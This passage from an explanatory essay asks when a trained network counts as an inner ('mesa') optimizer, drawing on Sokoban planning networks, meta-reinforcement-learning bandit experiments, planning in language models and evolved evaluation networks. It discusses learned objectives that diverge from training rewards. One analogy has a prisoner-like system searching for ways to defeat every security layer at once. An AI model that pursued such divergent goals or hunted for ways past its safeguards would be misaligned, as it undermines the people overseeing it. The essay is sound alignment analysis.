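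To find a square root, for example, a direct method guesses a number, squares it, checks whether the result is too high or too low, and guesses again. An amortized method might instead fit a straight line through two solved cases, √1 = 1 and √4 = 2. For 2.25, the line gives about 1.42, close to the true answer of 1.5. For 100, it gives 34, when the true answer is 10. The direct method still reaches 10, even without a solved case near 100.

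Millidge argues that this difference matters for safety. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can do things unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer's behaviour in new conditions depends on how well its function generalizes, and Millidge expects it to stay closer to past behaviour. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, searches through moves but uses learned estimates to decide which are worth examining. People also do both, acting mostly on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

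In these terms, an inner optimizer is a direct optimizer that training has built inside an amortized one. Millidge thought this would be difficult in the language models of 2022, because they compute each piece of text in a fixed number of steps, with no loop in which to run a long search. But a search could extend over many of these computations if the model wrote down intermediate results and read them back. Millidge thinks that prompting a model to reason step by step draws out a very basic form of direct optimization. The fixed number of steps is therefore less of an obstacle for a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

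On this view, a network can answer 7 # 3 = correctly without an inner optimizer. Training on many similar puzzles may have stored a mapping from worked examples to answers, and the prompt is then just an input to that mapping.

### The five biological cases

The water flea, *E. coli* and the habituating stickleback fail the criterion because none of them compares alternatives. The flea and the bacterium have a stored mapping from a cue to a prepared response, and the stickleback has a single response that gets weaker.

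The rat that stops pressing once the food is unattractive probably qualifies as an optimizer, because it appears to use what it knows about the result of each action and how much it now values that result. The habitual rat is harder to classify. It may store a value for each action and choose the action with the highest, which is a very small search. But if that were enough, an image classifier that gives the label with the highest score would also be an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues say it generally isn't. The view therefore has to require that the system work out the scores by evaluating the options against its objective. A habitual rat only looks up values left by earlier rewards. It did try out actions while learning, but each attempt took time and effort, so on Demski's account it was in the same position as the gambler.

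Biologists use "search" more loosely. Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues, most of them behavioural biologists, list its essential components as a functional goal, uncertainty about the goal's location, adaptive changes of position and, often, a stopping rule. A bird pecking across a patch of ground can search with all of these components without representing any goal.

Antibody selection is the hardest case. The B cells that bind best multiply repeatedly, which is selection in Demski's sense, and this happens inside the organism. It involves no model of the future, because the body has to make each antibody before it can test how well it binds. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* discusses this difference between trying things in the world and examining them in a model. It says that search in a model seems more powerful and more agent-like, and that evolution only ever samples a small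 part of the space of possible DNA sequences.

The 2019 definition doesn't mention a model. Requiring one would exclude antibodies, but it might also exclude gradient descent, one of the definition's own examples, because gradient descent measures a network's errors on actual data.

Whether the immune system counts then depends on what "explicitly represented" means. It might mean that something inside the system stands for the objective, as the stored number 20 stands for a temperature. Nothing in the immune system stands for tight binding, so on this reading it would be searching without an objective. The phrase could also mean that some identifiable part of the system determines how options score, so that changing this part changes which options win. The immune system meets this condition, because a different foreign molecule leads to different antibodies. So does natural selection, which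 Hubinger and colleagues treat as a base optimizer even though nothing in nature stores a formula for fitness. The first reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the second fits their examples better.

### A network that learned to plan

The most detailed evidence that training can produce search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make a level impossible. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a type of recurrent network (a network that carries activations forward from one step to the next) that became very good at the game without a built-in planning procedure. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

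In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of this type with 1.29 million weights on levels with four boxes. The network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. They used probes, which are simple models used to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted the direction in which boxes would move, up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy.

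A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations to see whether the agent would act on the altered plan. It did in 49% of cases on average. The figure was 82% when they tried all three other directions for a box and counted a success if any of them worked. The network therefore has a plan and acts on it.

The plan also improves when the network has more time to compute. When Taufeeque and colleagues showed the network the same picture six extra times before letting it move, its success rate rose by 4.7%, and the plan that the probe read became longer and more accurate. The agent sometimes gains time by walking in a circle at the start of a level, although each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The six extra looks removed about 75% of these early circles. The repeated pictures add no new evidence about the level, so the improvement must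 come from further computation. A table of stored answers would not improve with more time, but a slow calculation might, even if it compares no options.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no activation that recorded the value of a plan, and no sign that the network considered several plans at once. The benefit of extra time on a level also did not correspond to the amount of work that A*, a standard search algorithm, needed for the same level.

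Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) interpreted the evidence differently in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They used similar probes on a network of the same type and saw the network extend several plans in parallel, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They called this "suggestive" of a search that evaluates its options.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2024 network and worked out much of its mechanism from the weights. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square generally means that a box or the agent will later move from there in a particular direction. The network builds its plan in these channels.

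1. Boxes and targets in the picture activate a few squares next to them, which start off short pieces of path.
2. Fixed patterns of weights extend each piece by a square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They favour going straight and turn more weakly.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same patterns pass these back along a path, which erases routes that lead nowhere.
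4. If two routes for the same box compete, each suppresses the other, and the one with the slightly higher activation soon shuts the other off.

Clearing the stored contents of the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 10% for the other 37 channels. Clearing 37 path channels chosen at random still reduced it by 41%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections through which two routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately.

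Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an agentic inner optimizer whose learned values differ from its reward. The reward subtracts 0.6 for a 6-step route and 1.0 for a 10-step route, but the path channels do not record this difference. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and they used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

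The evidence for search is strong, since the network holds competing routes and keeps one. It is more debatable whether the network represents its objective. Targets and obstacles determine which routes gain activation, and an experimenter can change the outcome by altering these activations, which satisfies the looser reading of "explicitly represented". But the network doesn't compute a single score for a whole plan, and its preference for short routes exists only in the timing of the process. On the stricter reading, it might have only part of an objective.

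In 2024, careful researchers with full access to this network leaned towards saying it did not search, and a year later they called the same network an inner optimizer. Failing to find search is therefore weak evidence that a network does not search, until someone has traced how the network works. Sokoban is also an easy place to look for search, because the network lays out its plan on the same grid as the puzzle.

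### Planning inside language models

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues as mechanistic evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead, and examines whether language models do something similar when they write. It distinguishes between activations from which a probe can decode information about later text and activations that influence that text. To find the second kind, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another run and check whether the output changes.

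*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) criticizes most earlier work because it looked for a goal inside the model but not for reasoning directed at that goal. The paper sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model to produce it more than one position ahead. This representation must also shape the words in between, so that they lead up to it. For example, if a sentence is going to end in "owl", the article before it has to be "an".

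*Where's the Plan?* treats a 2025 study of rhyming couplets as the best earlier evidence of planning. The researchers found a representation of the rhyming word before the model had written the line. When they changed this representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* mentions evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this planning at the line break.

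How far ahead such plans reach seems to depend on the preceding text. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had two models, Llama and Qwen, generate random samples, and tested how well their activations predicted later ones. Predictions were much worse at greater distances, but they improved as context accumulated, until the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in later text for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. This is in-context adaptation of the planning itself, but the evidence comes only from prediction, and a model might just be settling into a pattern that is easy to predict.

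None of these results shows a language model comparing several candidate endings by a common standard. A model that settles on "owl" and then writes "an" is working towards a target, as a missile does. On the internal-search view, this evidence is not yet enough to count it as an optimizer.

### Is the criterion too narrow?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2019 that the definition excludes the systems it was meant to describe. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* starts with humans, the usual example of an inner optimizer. Barnett thinks people rarely search in the required sense. They consider perhaps three or four alternatives, found mostly through heuristics, and he sees little reason to believe that the brain compares them against an explicit objective.

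Barnett's other example is a network that has learned to go to the nearest key, because in training this was a good way to earn reward. It might follow a wall until a key comes into view and then move towards the key. A simple rule explains everything it does, though an observer might suppose that it wants keys and plans how to get them. Barnett considers this a failure of inner alignment, but the definition excludes it.

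One commenter answered the point about humans with three imaginary prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for the other hour. Five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, will all fail by chance only once in 100,000 times, so they are enough to hold Carol. But Alice and Bob can each look for a way to make all five fail together. Bob is therefore a security risk like Alice, even though his character is much closer to Carol's. By the same reasoning, a system can count as an inner optimizer even if it searches only occasionally, as people do when they work out how to get out of debt.

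That reply works for humans but not for the key-seeking network, which never searches. A co-author on the 2019 paper largely accepted this part of the objection. The co-author was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and with it the strict criterion, but wanted to keep the original worry that a system's goals generally differ from what it was selected for.

In the same discussion, a commenter asked why an objective stored in a neural network's connections shouldn't count as explicit. Barnett answered that something is explicit if its content is easy to extract, and predicted that extracting a coherent objective from a human brain would be very difficult.

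Ease of extraction is a poor test of whether an objective is explicit, because it depends on who is looking and with what tools. By that standard, the Sokoban network's objective would have become more explicit between 2024 and 2025, while its weights stayed the same. The internal-search view would then lose its main advantage, which is that it makes the objective a fact about the mechanism. The view keeps that advantage on the looser reading, where an objective is represented if some part of the system determines how options score, whether or not anyone has found that part. But on that reading, the immune system also has an objective.

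## The view that a learning rule running in the activations is enough

The internal-search view excludes the habitual rat, even though the rat earns more food as it learns. On the learning-rule view, that improvement is enough for a system to count as an optimizer, even if it never compares plans or predicts their results. Most of the evidence comes from meta-reinforcement learning, in which researchers use reinforcement learning to train a network on many related tasks until it can adapt quickly to a new one.

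### One bandit episode

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*, 2016) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*, 2016) trained recurrent networks on bandit problems, which are versions of a gambler's choice among slot machines. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is used only to adjust the network's weights. Both groups also gave the network the reward and its own last action as inputs.

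In the simplest experiment by Wang and colleagues, a network chooses between two machines, each of which gives a reward of 1 with some probability and otherwise 0. An episode is 100 pulls on the same pair, and the probabilities change between episodes. Training adjusted the weights over 20,000 episodes to increase the total reward. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new pairs. Suppose that in one test the left machine gives a reward 25% of the time and the right one 75%.

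1. The network's hidden state, the set of activations it carries from one step to the next, starts at the same values as in every episode. Nothing yet favours either machine, and the network happens to pull left.
2. The left machine pays nothing. The next input records that the last action was "left" and the last reward was 0.
3. The fixed weights combine this input with the old hidden state to produce a new one. If the machine had paid, the new hidden state would be different.
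4. From the new hidden state, the network computes a probability for each action. "Right" is now more likely than it was.
5. The cycle repeats, and after enough pulls the network chooses the right machine nearly every time.

In symbols,

$$h_t=F_\theta(h_{t-1},\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_t)$$

where h is the hidden state, a the action, r the reward and π the rule that turns a hidden state into a choice. The weights θ are the same at every step, so any change in behaviour during the episode has to come through h.

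The network lost less reward to poor choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms. It lost somewhat more than a near-optimal method based on Gittins indices. The network did no better than chance when Wang and colleagues removed the reward from its inputs.

Duan and colleagues tried larger problems. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, random choice earned about 50 on average, and always pulling the machine with the best record so far earned 77.1. The network earned 83.5, about the same as the Gittins method at 82.8. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the Gittins method's 463.7. They then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it did as well as the method itself. So the network could carry out a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

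### What the learned procedure can do

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) proposed that a learning procedure arises in a network's activations when three conditions hold: the network is recurrent and its inputs include its recent actions and rewards, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights, and the environment presents a series of related tasks, so that the network has to keep identifying the current one.

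They suggested that the brain meets all three conditions. Dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected. On their theory, this signal slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, which then does its own, faster learning through changes in its activity.

Wang and colleagues' model reproduced a well-known 1949 result by Harry Harlow. Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, and replaced both objects after six choices. Practised monkeys had to guess on the first choice but were right on all the later ones. Wang and colleagues gave networks the same task with pictures on a simulated screen. Of 50 trained networks, 14 reached top performance, and these learned each new pair from a single trial with their weights frozen. But the simple rule "stay with a picture that was rewarded, otherwise switch"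 solves the whole task, and training could have supplied that response in advance.

Another experiment, the two-step task, is harder to explain this way. In the 2016 version, action A leads to room X three times out of four and otherwise to room Y, while action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which room is better changes between episodes. If the network chooses B, ends up in X even though B usually leads to Y, and gets a reward, a model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat B, because B came before the reward. A model-based learner switches to A, because A leads to X more often. If X is the better room, A leads to a reward 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, of the time, and B only 30%. The network switched to A, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it.

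A network could behave like this without looking ahead, by inferring from recent rewards which room is good and taking a prepared action for each answer. Wang and colleagues could not exclude that strategy in 2018, so the supplement to their paper includes a more direct test of planning. The network had to move among 32 states whose rewards were rearranged in every episode, and it received the new layout as part of its input. It had five steps to compute before making five moves. It came close to the best possible score and beat a strategy of heading straight for the largest reward. This is good evidence of planning, which matters to the internal-search view, but not of learning from experience, because the input specified the rewards from the start.

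The clearest sign of a learning rule comes from bandits whose payouts change during an episode. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the learning rate should be high when payouts change often, because old results soon go out of date, and low when they are steady, so that a short run of luck doesn't count for too much. Wang and colleagues estimated the network's learning rate from its choices and found that it rose in volatile periods, as it does in people given the same task. About 37% of the network's units tracked how volatile the payouts were. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most closely, the network learned more slowly.

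The network's estimated learning rates were also far higher than the 0.00005 used in training. The comparison is loose, since the network's rates scale changes to an estimate and the training rate scales changes to weights. But the network's rates varied with the task, while the researchers chose the training rate, so the network was not just continuing its training.

The learned procedure can also give up reward to gain information. In one experiment from 2016, the network had five pulls in total on 11 machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the exact amount identified the machine that paid 5. Trying the first ten in turn until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average over five pulls. Pulling the eleventh first earns at most 1 on that pull but 5 on each of the next four, for about 20.5 in all. The trained network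 used this second strategy, which neither Thompson sampling nor UCB did.

In another simulation, Wang and colleagues replaced the reward input with a reward prediction error and then altered it. The network chose a lever more often when they raised this signal after the lever had given no food, and less often when they lowered it after the lever had given food. Real animals had shifted their choices in the same way when experimenters stimulated or blocked dopamine. The network's weights were frozen throughout, so the learned procedure was following the signal even when it no longer matched the food. If this network has an inner objective, the signal is the obvious candidate.

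More recent recordings from rats fit the theory about the brain. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (2026) followed rats as they learned a new rule about how food sites run out and refill. As the rats mastered the rule, activity in their prefrontal cortex came to reflect it, and this changed how the cortex learned the value of each option from rewards. But nobody can freeze a rat's synapses, so the recordings can't separate learning in activity from learning in connections as clearly as the simulations do.

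### Why training would build a second learner

In a 2020 discussion, Abram Demski suggested two reasons why training, which already includes a learning algorithm, might produce another. Rewards during training may be so rare that a network does better with its own reward function, which gives faster feedback. Or training may adjust the weights too slowly or too rigidly for the task.

In an exchange with Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, Hubinger offered an explanation based on timing. In a typical set-up, training updates the weights only after the episode ends. By then the network has made all 100 pulls, so an update can't help with any of them. If playing well requires learning during the episode, the network has to do that learning itself.

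Mikulik replied that this isn't true of reinforcement learning in general, since an engineer could update the weights after every pull. He expected a recurrent network trained this way on many bandits to still learn to learn. Hubinger answered that even then, gradient descent can use the result of an action only after the network has taken the action and received the reward, so any computation needed to choose well has to happen inside the network.

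Mikulik thought this version of the argument proved much less. An update made after the second pull could use that pull's result in time for the third, so timing doesn't explain why the network should keep its record of earlier pulls in its activations. Timing explains only the computation within a single step, which Mikulik would not call learning because he reserved that word for lasting changes.

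Hubinger offered language modelling as a counterexample, because a model has to learn from the prompt what the writer is trying to do in order to continue it well. Mikulik accepted this, and added that a future model given new mathematical definitions and asked for an original proof would have to learn in the everyday sense. But Mikulik pointed out that the model might not need an inner reinforcement learning algorithm to do so, which is a weaker conclusion than the bandit experiments had suggested.

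Mikulik's explanation was that gradient descent is a poor way to track what happens within an episode. With two machines, a good player needs only four numbers, the wins and losses on each machine. A loss on the left machine raises its loss count by one. A recurrent network can make that change to its activations in one step. Gradient descent would have to make it through small changes to the weights, and the weights that encode the new counts may not be close to those that encode the old ones.

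This explanation seems stronger than the one based on timing, because it would still hold if training updated the weights after every pull. Both explain why a trained network would adapt, but neither settles whether adapting gives it an objective. Rohin Shah, who had called Botvinick's result basic RL theory, did not think the result was evidence even of an internal search.

### When training favours adaptation

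One of the conditions Wang and colleagues proposed was a variety of tasks. In *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested its effect on small transformers trained to predict correct answers rather than to earn rewards. Borrowing from research on plasticity, they varied environmental stability (how far the correct answers stay the same from one batch of training prompts to the next) and cue reliability (how accurate the examples within a prompt are).

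In their first task, a prompt gives ten points from a wave, y = A sin(x + φ), with random noise added to the heights. The transformer must predict the wave's height at one more position. All prompts in a batch use the same wave. At a stability of 1 the wave never changes between batches, and at 0 every batch has a new one. The ten points are the cues, and more noise makes them less reliable.

The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 kinds of handwritten character. Each kind has a label, 0 or 1, which may flip between batches. A prompt shows two labelled characters and then an unlabelled one. The unlabelled character is always of the same kind as one of the first two. Cue reliability is the probability that a label in the prompt is correct.

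In both tasks, the transformer can take its answer from the prompt or from what its weights have stored. To find out which it does, Ku and colleagues wrote test prompts whose examples conflicted with the current training environment and computed

$$S=\frac{E_{\text{weights}}}{E_{\text{prompt}}+E_{\text{weights}}}$$

where E_prompt is the transformer's error if the prompt is right, and E_weights is its error if the training environment is right. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If E_prompt is 0.1 and E_weights is 0.9, the score is 0.9, so a high score means that the transformer follows the prompt. One passage in the first version of the paper gives the direction the wrong way round, but the formula is clear, and the slides for the 2026 conference version, *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, agree with it.

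The transformers relied more on their weights as the environment became more stable, and the score fell steeply as stability approached 1. They relied more on the prompt when the examples were more reliable, especially in unstable environments. On Omniglot with perfectly reliable labels, however, transformers could go on using the prompt even though the labels never changed. Biologists would expect an organism to lose a flexible response it no longer needs, because the response usually has some disadvantage, but a transformer that can copy a correct label gains little by memorizing it.

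Whether the transformers relied on the prompt or on their weights also changed during training. On Omniglot in a stable environment, they used the prompt at first and their weights later. Ku and colleagues compare this to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first appears only in response to the environment becomes fixed in the genes. With the waves, the order could be the opposite. Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each strategy is to learn. Memorizing 1,623 labels takes a long time and copying one is easy, whereas a single wave is easy to store and a general method for fitting waves is hard to learn. They tested this explanation by cutting the number of characters to 100, which made memorizing easy, and the order on Omniglot reversed.

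Other work supports the general picture. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* presents a Bayesian model that is also based on a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The model predicts transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without using their weights. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same rule-learning task. Changes in the diversity and repetition of the training examples affected the people and the transformers in very similar ways.

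The wave task is more useful to the learning-rule view than Omniglot is. A transformer can solve Omniglot by finding the matching character and copying its label, which is a cue-driven response like the water flea's. Ku and colleagues give the flea's helmet as one example of the biological counterpart to in-context learning. In the wave task, the transformer has to combine several points, because many waves pass through any one point and noise makes each point slightly wrong. That could involve a learning rule, but Ku and colleagues compare only what adaptation is good for and do not claim that the mechanisms are alike. Their experiments show when training favours in-context adaptation, but not how the transformer does it.

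### Evaluation signals that part from fitness

The researchers supplied the bandit networks' rewards, but an animal has to produce its own. A rat will press a lever for water sweetened with saccharin, which gives it no energy. Evolution presumably favoured a taste for sweet things because they were usually nourishing, but the rat learns from the taste itself. If fitness is the base objective, sweetness is part of an inner objective. Saccharin lets us tell the two apart, much as a blue door lets us tell "reach a door" from "reach something red".

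David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this arrangement in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network had fixed weights and turned what the creature sensed into a single number for how good its situation was. The action network chose what to do, and a learning algorithm adjusted its weights during the creature's life. If the evaluation rose from one moment to the next, the algorithm made the creature's last action more likely in similar situations, and if the evaluation fell, less likely.

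Suppose a creature two squares from a plant has an evaluation of 0.3. It steps forward, the evaluation rises to 0.5, and it becomes more inclined to approach plants. If its evaluation network had given high numbers to predators, it would have learned to approach them by the same process and become good at it with practice. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, so evolution could remove such evaluations, but only through the deaths of the creatures that had them.

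Populations that could both evolve and learn generally lasted longer than populations that could do only one. In one long-lived population, Ackley and Littman found that selection at first preserved the inherited evaluation of plants, from which each creature learned to approach food. Later generations directly inherited the tendency to approach food, and selection on the evaluation weakened, so the evaluation could drift away from fitness.

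The evaluation network is a more literal objective than anything in the bandit networks. It is a separate component that exists before the creature has learned anything, and an experimenter could find out which situations it rates highly by showing it different ones. The creature never searches through plans, so the internal-search view would not count it as an optimizer. But a creature with a bad evaluation network gets steadily better at pursuing the wrong thing, which is what people who worry about inner alignment fear. This makes the creature the best argument for the learning-rule view.

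If genes correspond to weights, then the changes to the creature's action network correspond to a network's activations. A trained network would be like the creature if it computed its own evaluations and learned from them as it ran. Demski suggested this might happen when rewards are rare. The experiments by Duan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues do not show this, because their networks estimate how much reward to expect but receive the reward itself from outside.

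### The five cases, and the fish that learns without reward

The water flea and *E. coli* fail the criterion because neither improves its response through a series of experiences. The rat meets the criterion whether it presses the lever out of habit or to get the food. If making antibodies counts as behaviour, the immune system meets it too, and its evaluation signal is how tightly the antibodies bind.

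The stickleback that gradually stops exploring a harmless place is the difficult case, because it learns by the definition of Wright and colleagues, but no reward follows anything it does. Suppose V is the fish's estimate of how much there is to discover in the place, and r is what it discovers on each visit, which is always 0. If V starts at 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.5, the Rescorla–Wagner rule reduces V to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over three visits, and the fish explores less each time.

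There is a sense in which even this rule optimizes something. Take half the squared error of the estimate and differentiate it:

$$L(V)=\tfrac12(r-V)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{dV}=-(r-V),\qquad V-a\frac{dL}{dV}=V+a(r-V)$$

The expression on the right is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, so each visit amounts to one step of gradient descent on the error. Someone could therefore say that the fish has an objective after all, namely an accurate estimate.

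But a thermometer obeys the same equation. In warm water, it closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between its reading and the water's temperature each second, and nobody thinks it has an objective. The error changes only the thermometer's reading or the fish's estimate. It doesn't reinforce actions according to their results, as the rat's food and the bandit networks' rewards do.

The learning-rule view therefore needs a narrower criterion than learning. A network should count as an inner optimizer only if its activations contain an evaluation signal that changes which actions it later chooses. Otherwise the view would also count the individuals in the simulation by Wright and colleagues, which only combined old cues with new ones. Mikulik later took a similar position about the vocabulary, writing that it had been a mistake to call the main idea of the 2019 paper "mesa-optimisation"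 and that he would now choose something like "learned goal-directedness".

By the narrower criterion, the bandit networks are inner optimizers and the habituating fish is not. A language model that reads three worked sums and gives the answer 20 is closer to the fish, because the prompt contains correct answers to fit but no outcomes of the model's own attempts to learn from. If the prompt also reported a score for each of the model's earlier attempts, and the model used those scores, it would be closer to the bandit networks.

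## The view that adaptation is only a policy responding to its observations

Rohin Shah thought the bandit experiments gave no reason to suppose there was an inner optimizer. He was replying to readers of *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* who took the experiments as important evidence. He argued that any good policy would explore and then settle on the better machine, because a policy has to use its observations to work out how to act. A network that plays Pong also uses the ball's position to work out where to move its paddle, and nobody says that a second learning algorithm has emerged inside it.

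### Looking at the ball

This objection draws on the theory of partial observability, which concerns agents that can't see everything they need to know. Pong is a mild case. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the player needs at least two. In a bandit problem, the agent can't see which machine pays better and can learn this only from past pulls. In both cases the best action depends on history, so training that rewards good play should produce a policy that depends on history too.

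Suppose one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the player doesn't know which is which. A win on the left machine or a loss on the right one multiplies the odds that the left machine is the better one by nine. The other two results divide those odds by nine. The best policy therefore needs only a tally that goes up by one for each result in favour of the left machine and down by one for each result against it. The player pulls left if the tally is above zero and right if it is below. An observer would see the player try a machine, switch after some losses and eventually settle on one, but the policy producing this behaviour only updates a counter and compares it with zero.

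Shah did not deny that the network's improvement happens in its activations, and thought it reasonable to describe the network both as conditioning on observations and as giving rise to a separate learning algorithm. But Shah objected to treating this as a new finding. If "inner optimization" means that a policy learns without gradient descent, Shah couldn't imagine an intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning that lacked it. The term could also mean that the weights encode a search algorithm, but Shah thought the experiments provided almost no evidence of that.

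### From a fixed rule to drifting weather

Abram Demski was more worried about inner optimizers than Shah, but he gave the view its best illustration. In a place where rainy days always come in pairs, a system trained to predict the weather will expect a second rainy day after the first, and nobody would call that learning. If rainy spells instead vary in length, so that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, the system predicts rainy weather better after seeing a single rainy day, which already sounds like "one-shot learning". If the chance of more rain also grows with the length of the spell, the system keeps improving at predicting rain as it sees more rainy days, although its weights are frozen.

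A simple formula behaves in this way. Suppose each place has its own constant chance of rain, and every chance between 0 and 1 is equally common. After k rainy days out of n, the best prediction for the next day is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With no data, this fixed formula gives a 0.5 probability of rain. The probability rises to 0.67 after one rainy day, 0.75 after two, and 0.8 after three. If the fourth day is sunny, it falls back to 0.67.

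But we can also write the same predictor as a learning rule:

$$p\leftarrow p+\frac{1}{n+3}\,(x-p)$$

Here x is 1 if the new day is rainy and 0 if it is sunny, and n is the number of days before it. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate that falls from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5 as evidence builds up. The first rainy day moves the prediction a third of the way from 0.5 to 1, which again gives 0.67. The two versions agree on every history, so no weather record could show whether a system "learns" or "applies a formula". The changing learning rate here follows from a fixed formula, although in the bandit experiments a changing rate looked like the clearest sign of a learning rule.

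In Demski's last version, the rules of the weather also drift. Suppose ten sunny days are followed by three rainy ones. The formula gives 4/15, or 0.27, because it weights all thirteen days equally. The Rescorla–Wagner rule with a constant rate of 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0.5 gives about 0.88, because it gives the sunny days little weight. The formula is right if the chance of rain never changes, but the rule may do better if it changes. A system trained on both kinds of place has to work out from the record how quickly old days stop being informative. It may also have to detect patterns such as rain, rain, sun.

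Demski thought that a good model of such weather would start to look like a general-purpose learning algorithm, although the story didn't require a new agent inside the model. But at some level of sophistication, training may produce general adaptation more easily than a separate response to every kind of weather, and Demski allowed that the result might then count as inner optimization. One commenter saw no sharp line in this progression, and said the difference was like that between warm and hot water rather than between water and ice.

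### Locating a task

When a language model is given a prompt, the hidden fact is what kind of text the prompt is. GPT-3, for example, did arithmetic after a few worked examples. Demski credits nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, a blog post about the paper by Brown and colleagues, with arguing that the model probably did not learn arithmetic from these examples. More likely, the examples let the model identify the task as arithmetic, and it then used an ability that training had already stored in its weights.

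The prompt with the # sign fits this account well. The three sums can pick out one rule, but they don't show how to add or double. The biological equivalent is the cue-driven plasticity that Frankenhuis and colleagues describe. For *E. coli*, lactose is a cue that maltose is probably coming next, but it doesn't give the bacterium the ability to digest maltose.

The line between locating a task and learning one is hard to draw. Suppose training has taught a model 32 operations, such as adding or doubling, and the model can carry out any one of them after any other. It can then follow 32 × 32, or 1,024, two-step rules, most of which it may never have encountered. When three examples lead it to one of these, we could say that it located a rule among 1,024 or that it built a new rule out of two operations. Demski's example was a parody of *Harry Potter*. A model that writes one relies on a lot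 of prior knowledge and couldn't learn the same task from scratch in an alien language, but it does perform a new task after very little demonstration. Demski leaned towards thinking there is a real distinction between a general learning algorithm and a very good model of shifting regularities, but was not sure where GPT-3 fell and had "no idea" about the bandit networks.

### A function from history to behaviour

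Biology supplies a formal basis for the view. Wright and colleagues equate an animal's learning rules with behavioural rules of thumb, and treat the resulting reaction norms as mathematical functions. In the simplest notation,

$$y_t=f_g(x_1,x_2,\dots,x_t)$$

where g is the animal's genotype, the x's are its experiences in order, and y is its behaviour at time t. Experience changes what goes into the function, but the function stays the same throughout the animal's life. Natural selection acts on the function over many generations. If we replace g with a network's weights, the equation describes in-context adaptation, and training takes the place of selection.

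As with the worked sums, whether this function describes learning depends on the length of a time event. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has an ordinary reaction norm if the whole prompt counts as one event, and it learns if each token counts as one. Brown and colleagues effectively used events shorter than the whole prompt when they reported how performance rose with the number of examples.

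The coarser division looks especially natural for a transformer, because in principle a transformer can recompute everything it "remembers" from its input text. Commenters in 2020 argued about whether this separates it from a recurrent network. One said that it doesn't, since a hidden state is only an incomplete summary of the history, and a large enough transformer can derive the same summary from the full text. Another proposed an exception, a game in which a player must announce a scrambled version of a secret number and later reveal the number itself. A recurrent network can generate a random number and store it, but a transformer has only the scrambled version in its history, and unscrambling it would take far too much computation. The commenter soon realized that if the input also contains random digits, the transformer can derive the secret from them whenever it is needed.

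### An argument that covers too much

A person's genes also fix a function from history to behaviour. When someone spends a year learning French, their later behaviour is the output of that function for a history that includes the lessons. If this meant that they hadn't learned, nobody would ever have learned anything. The same reasoning would rule out planning. A chess program maps positions to moves, and the heating planner maps a temperature to a length of time, but both do so by searching.

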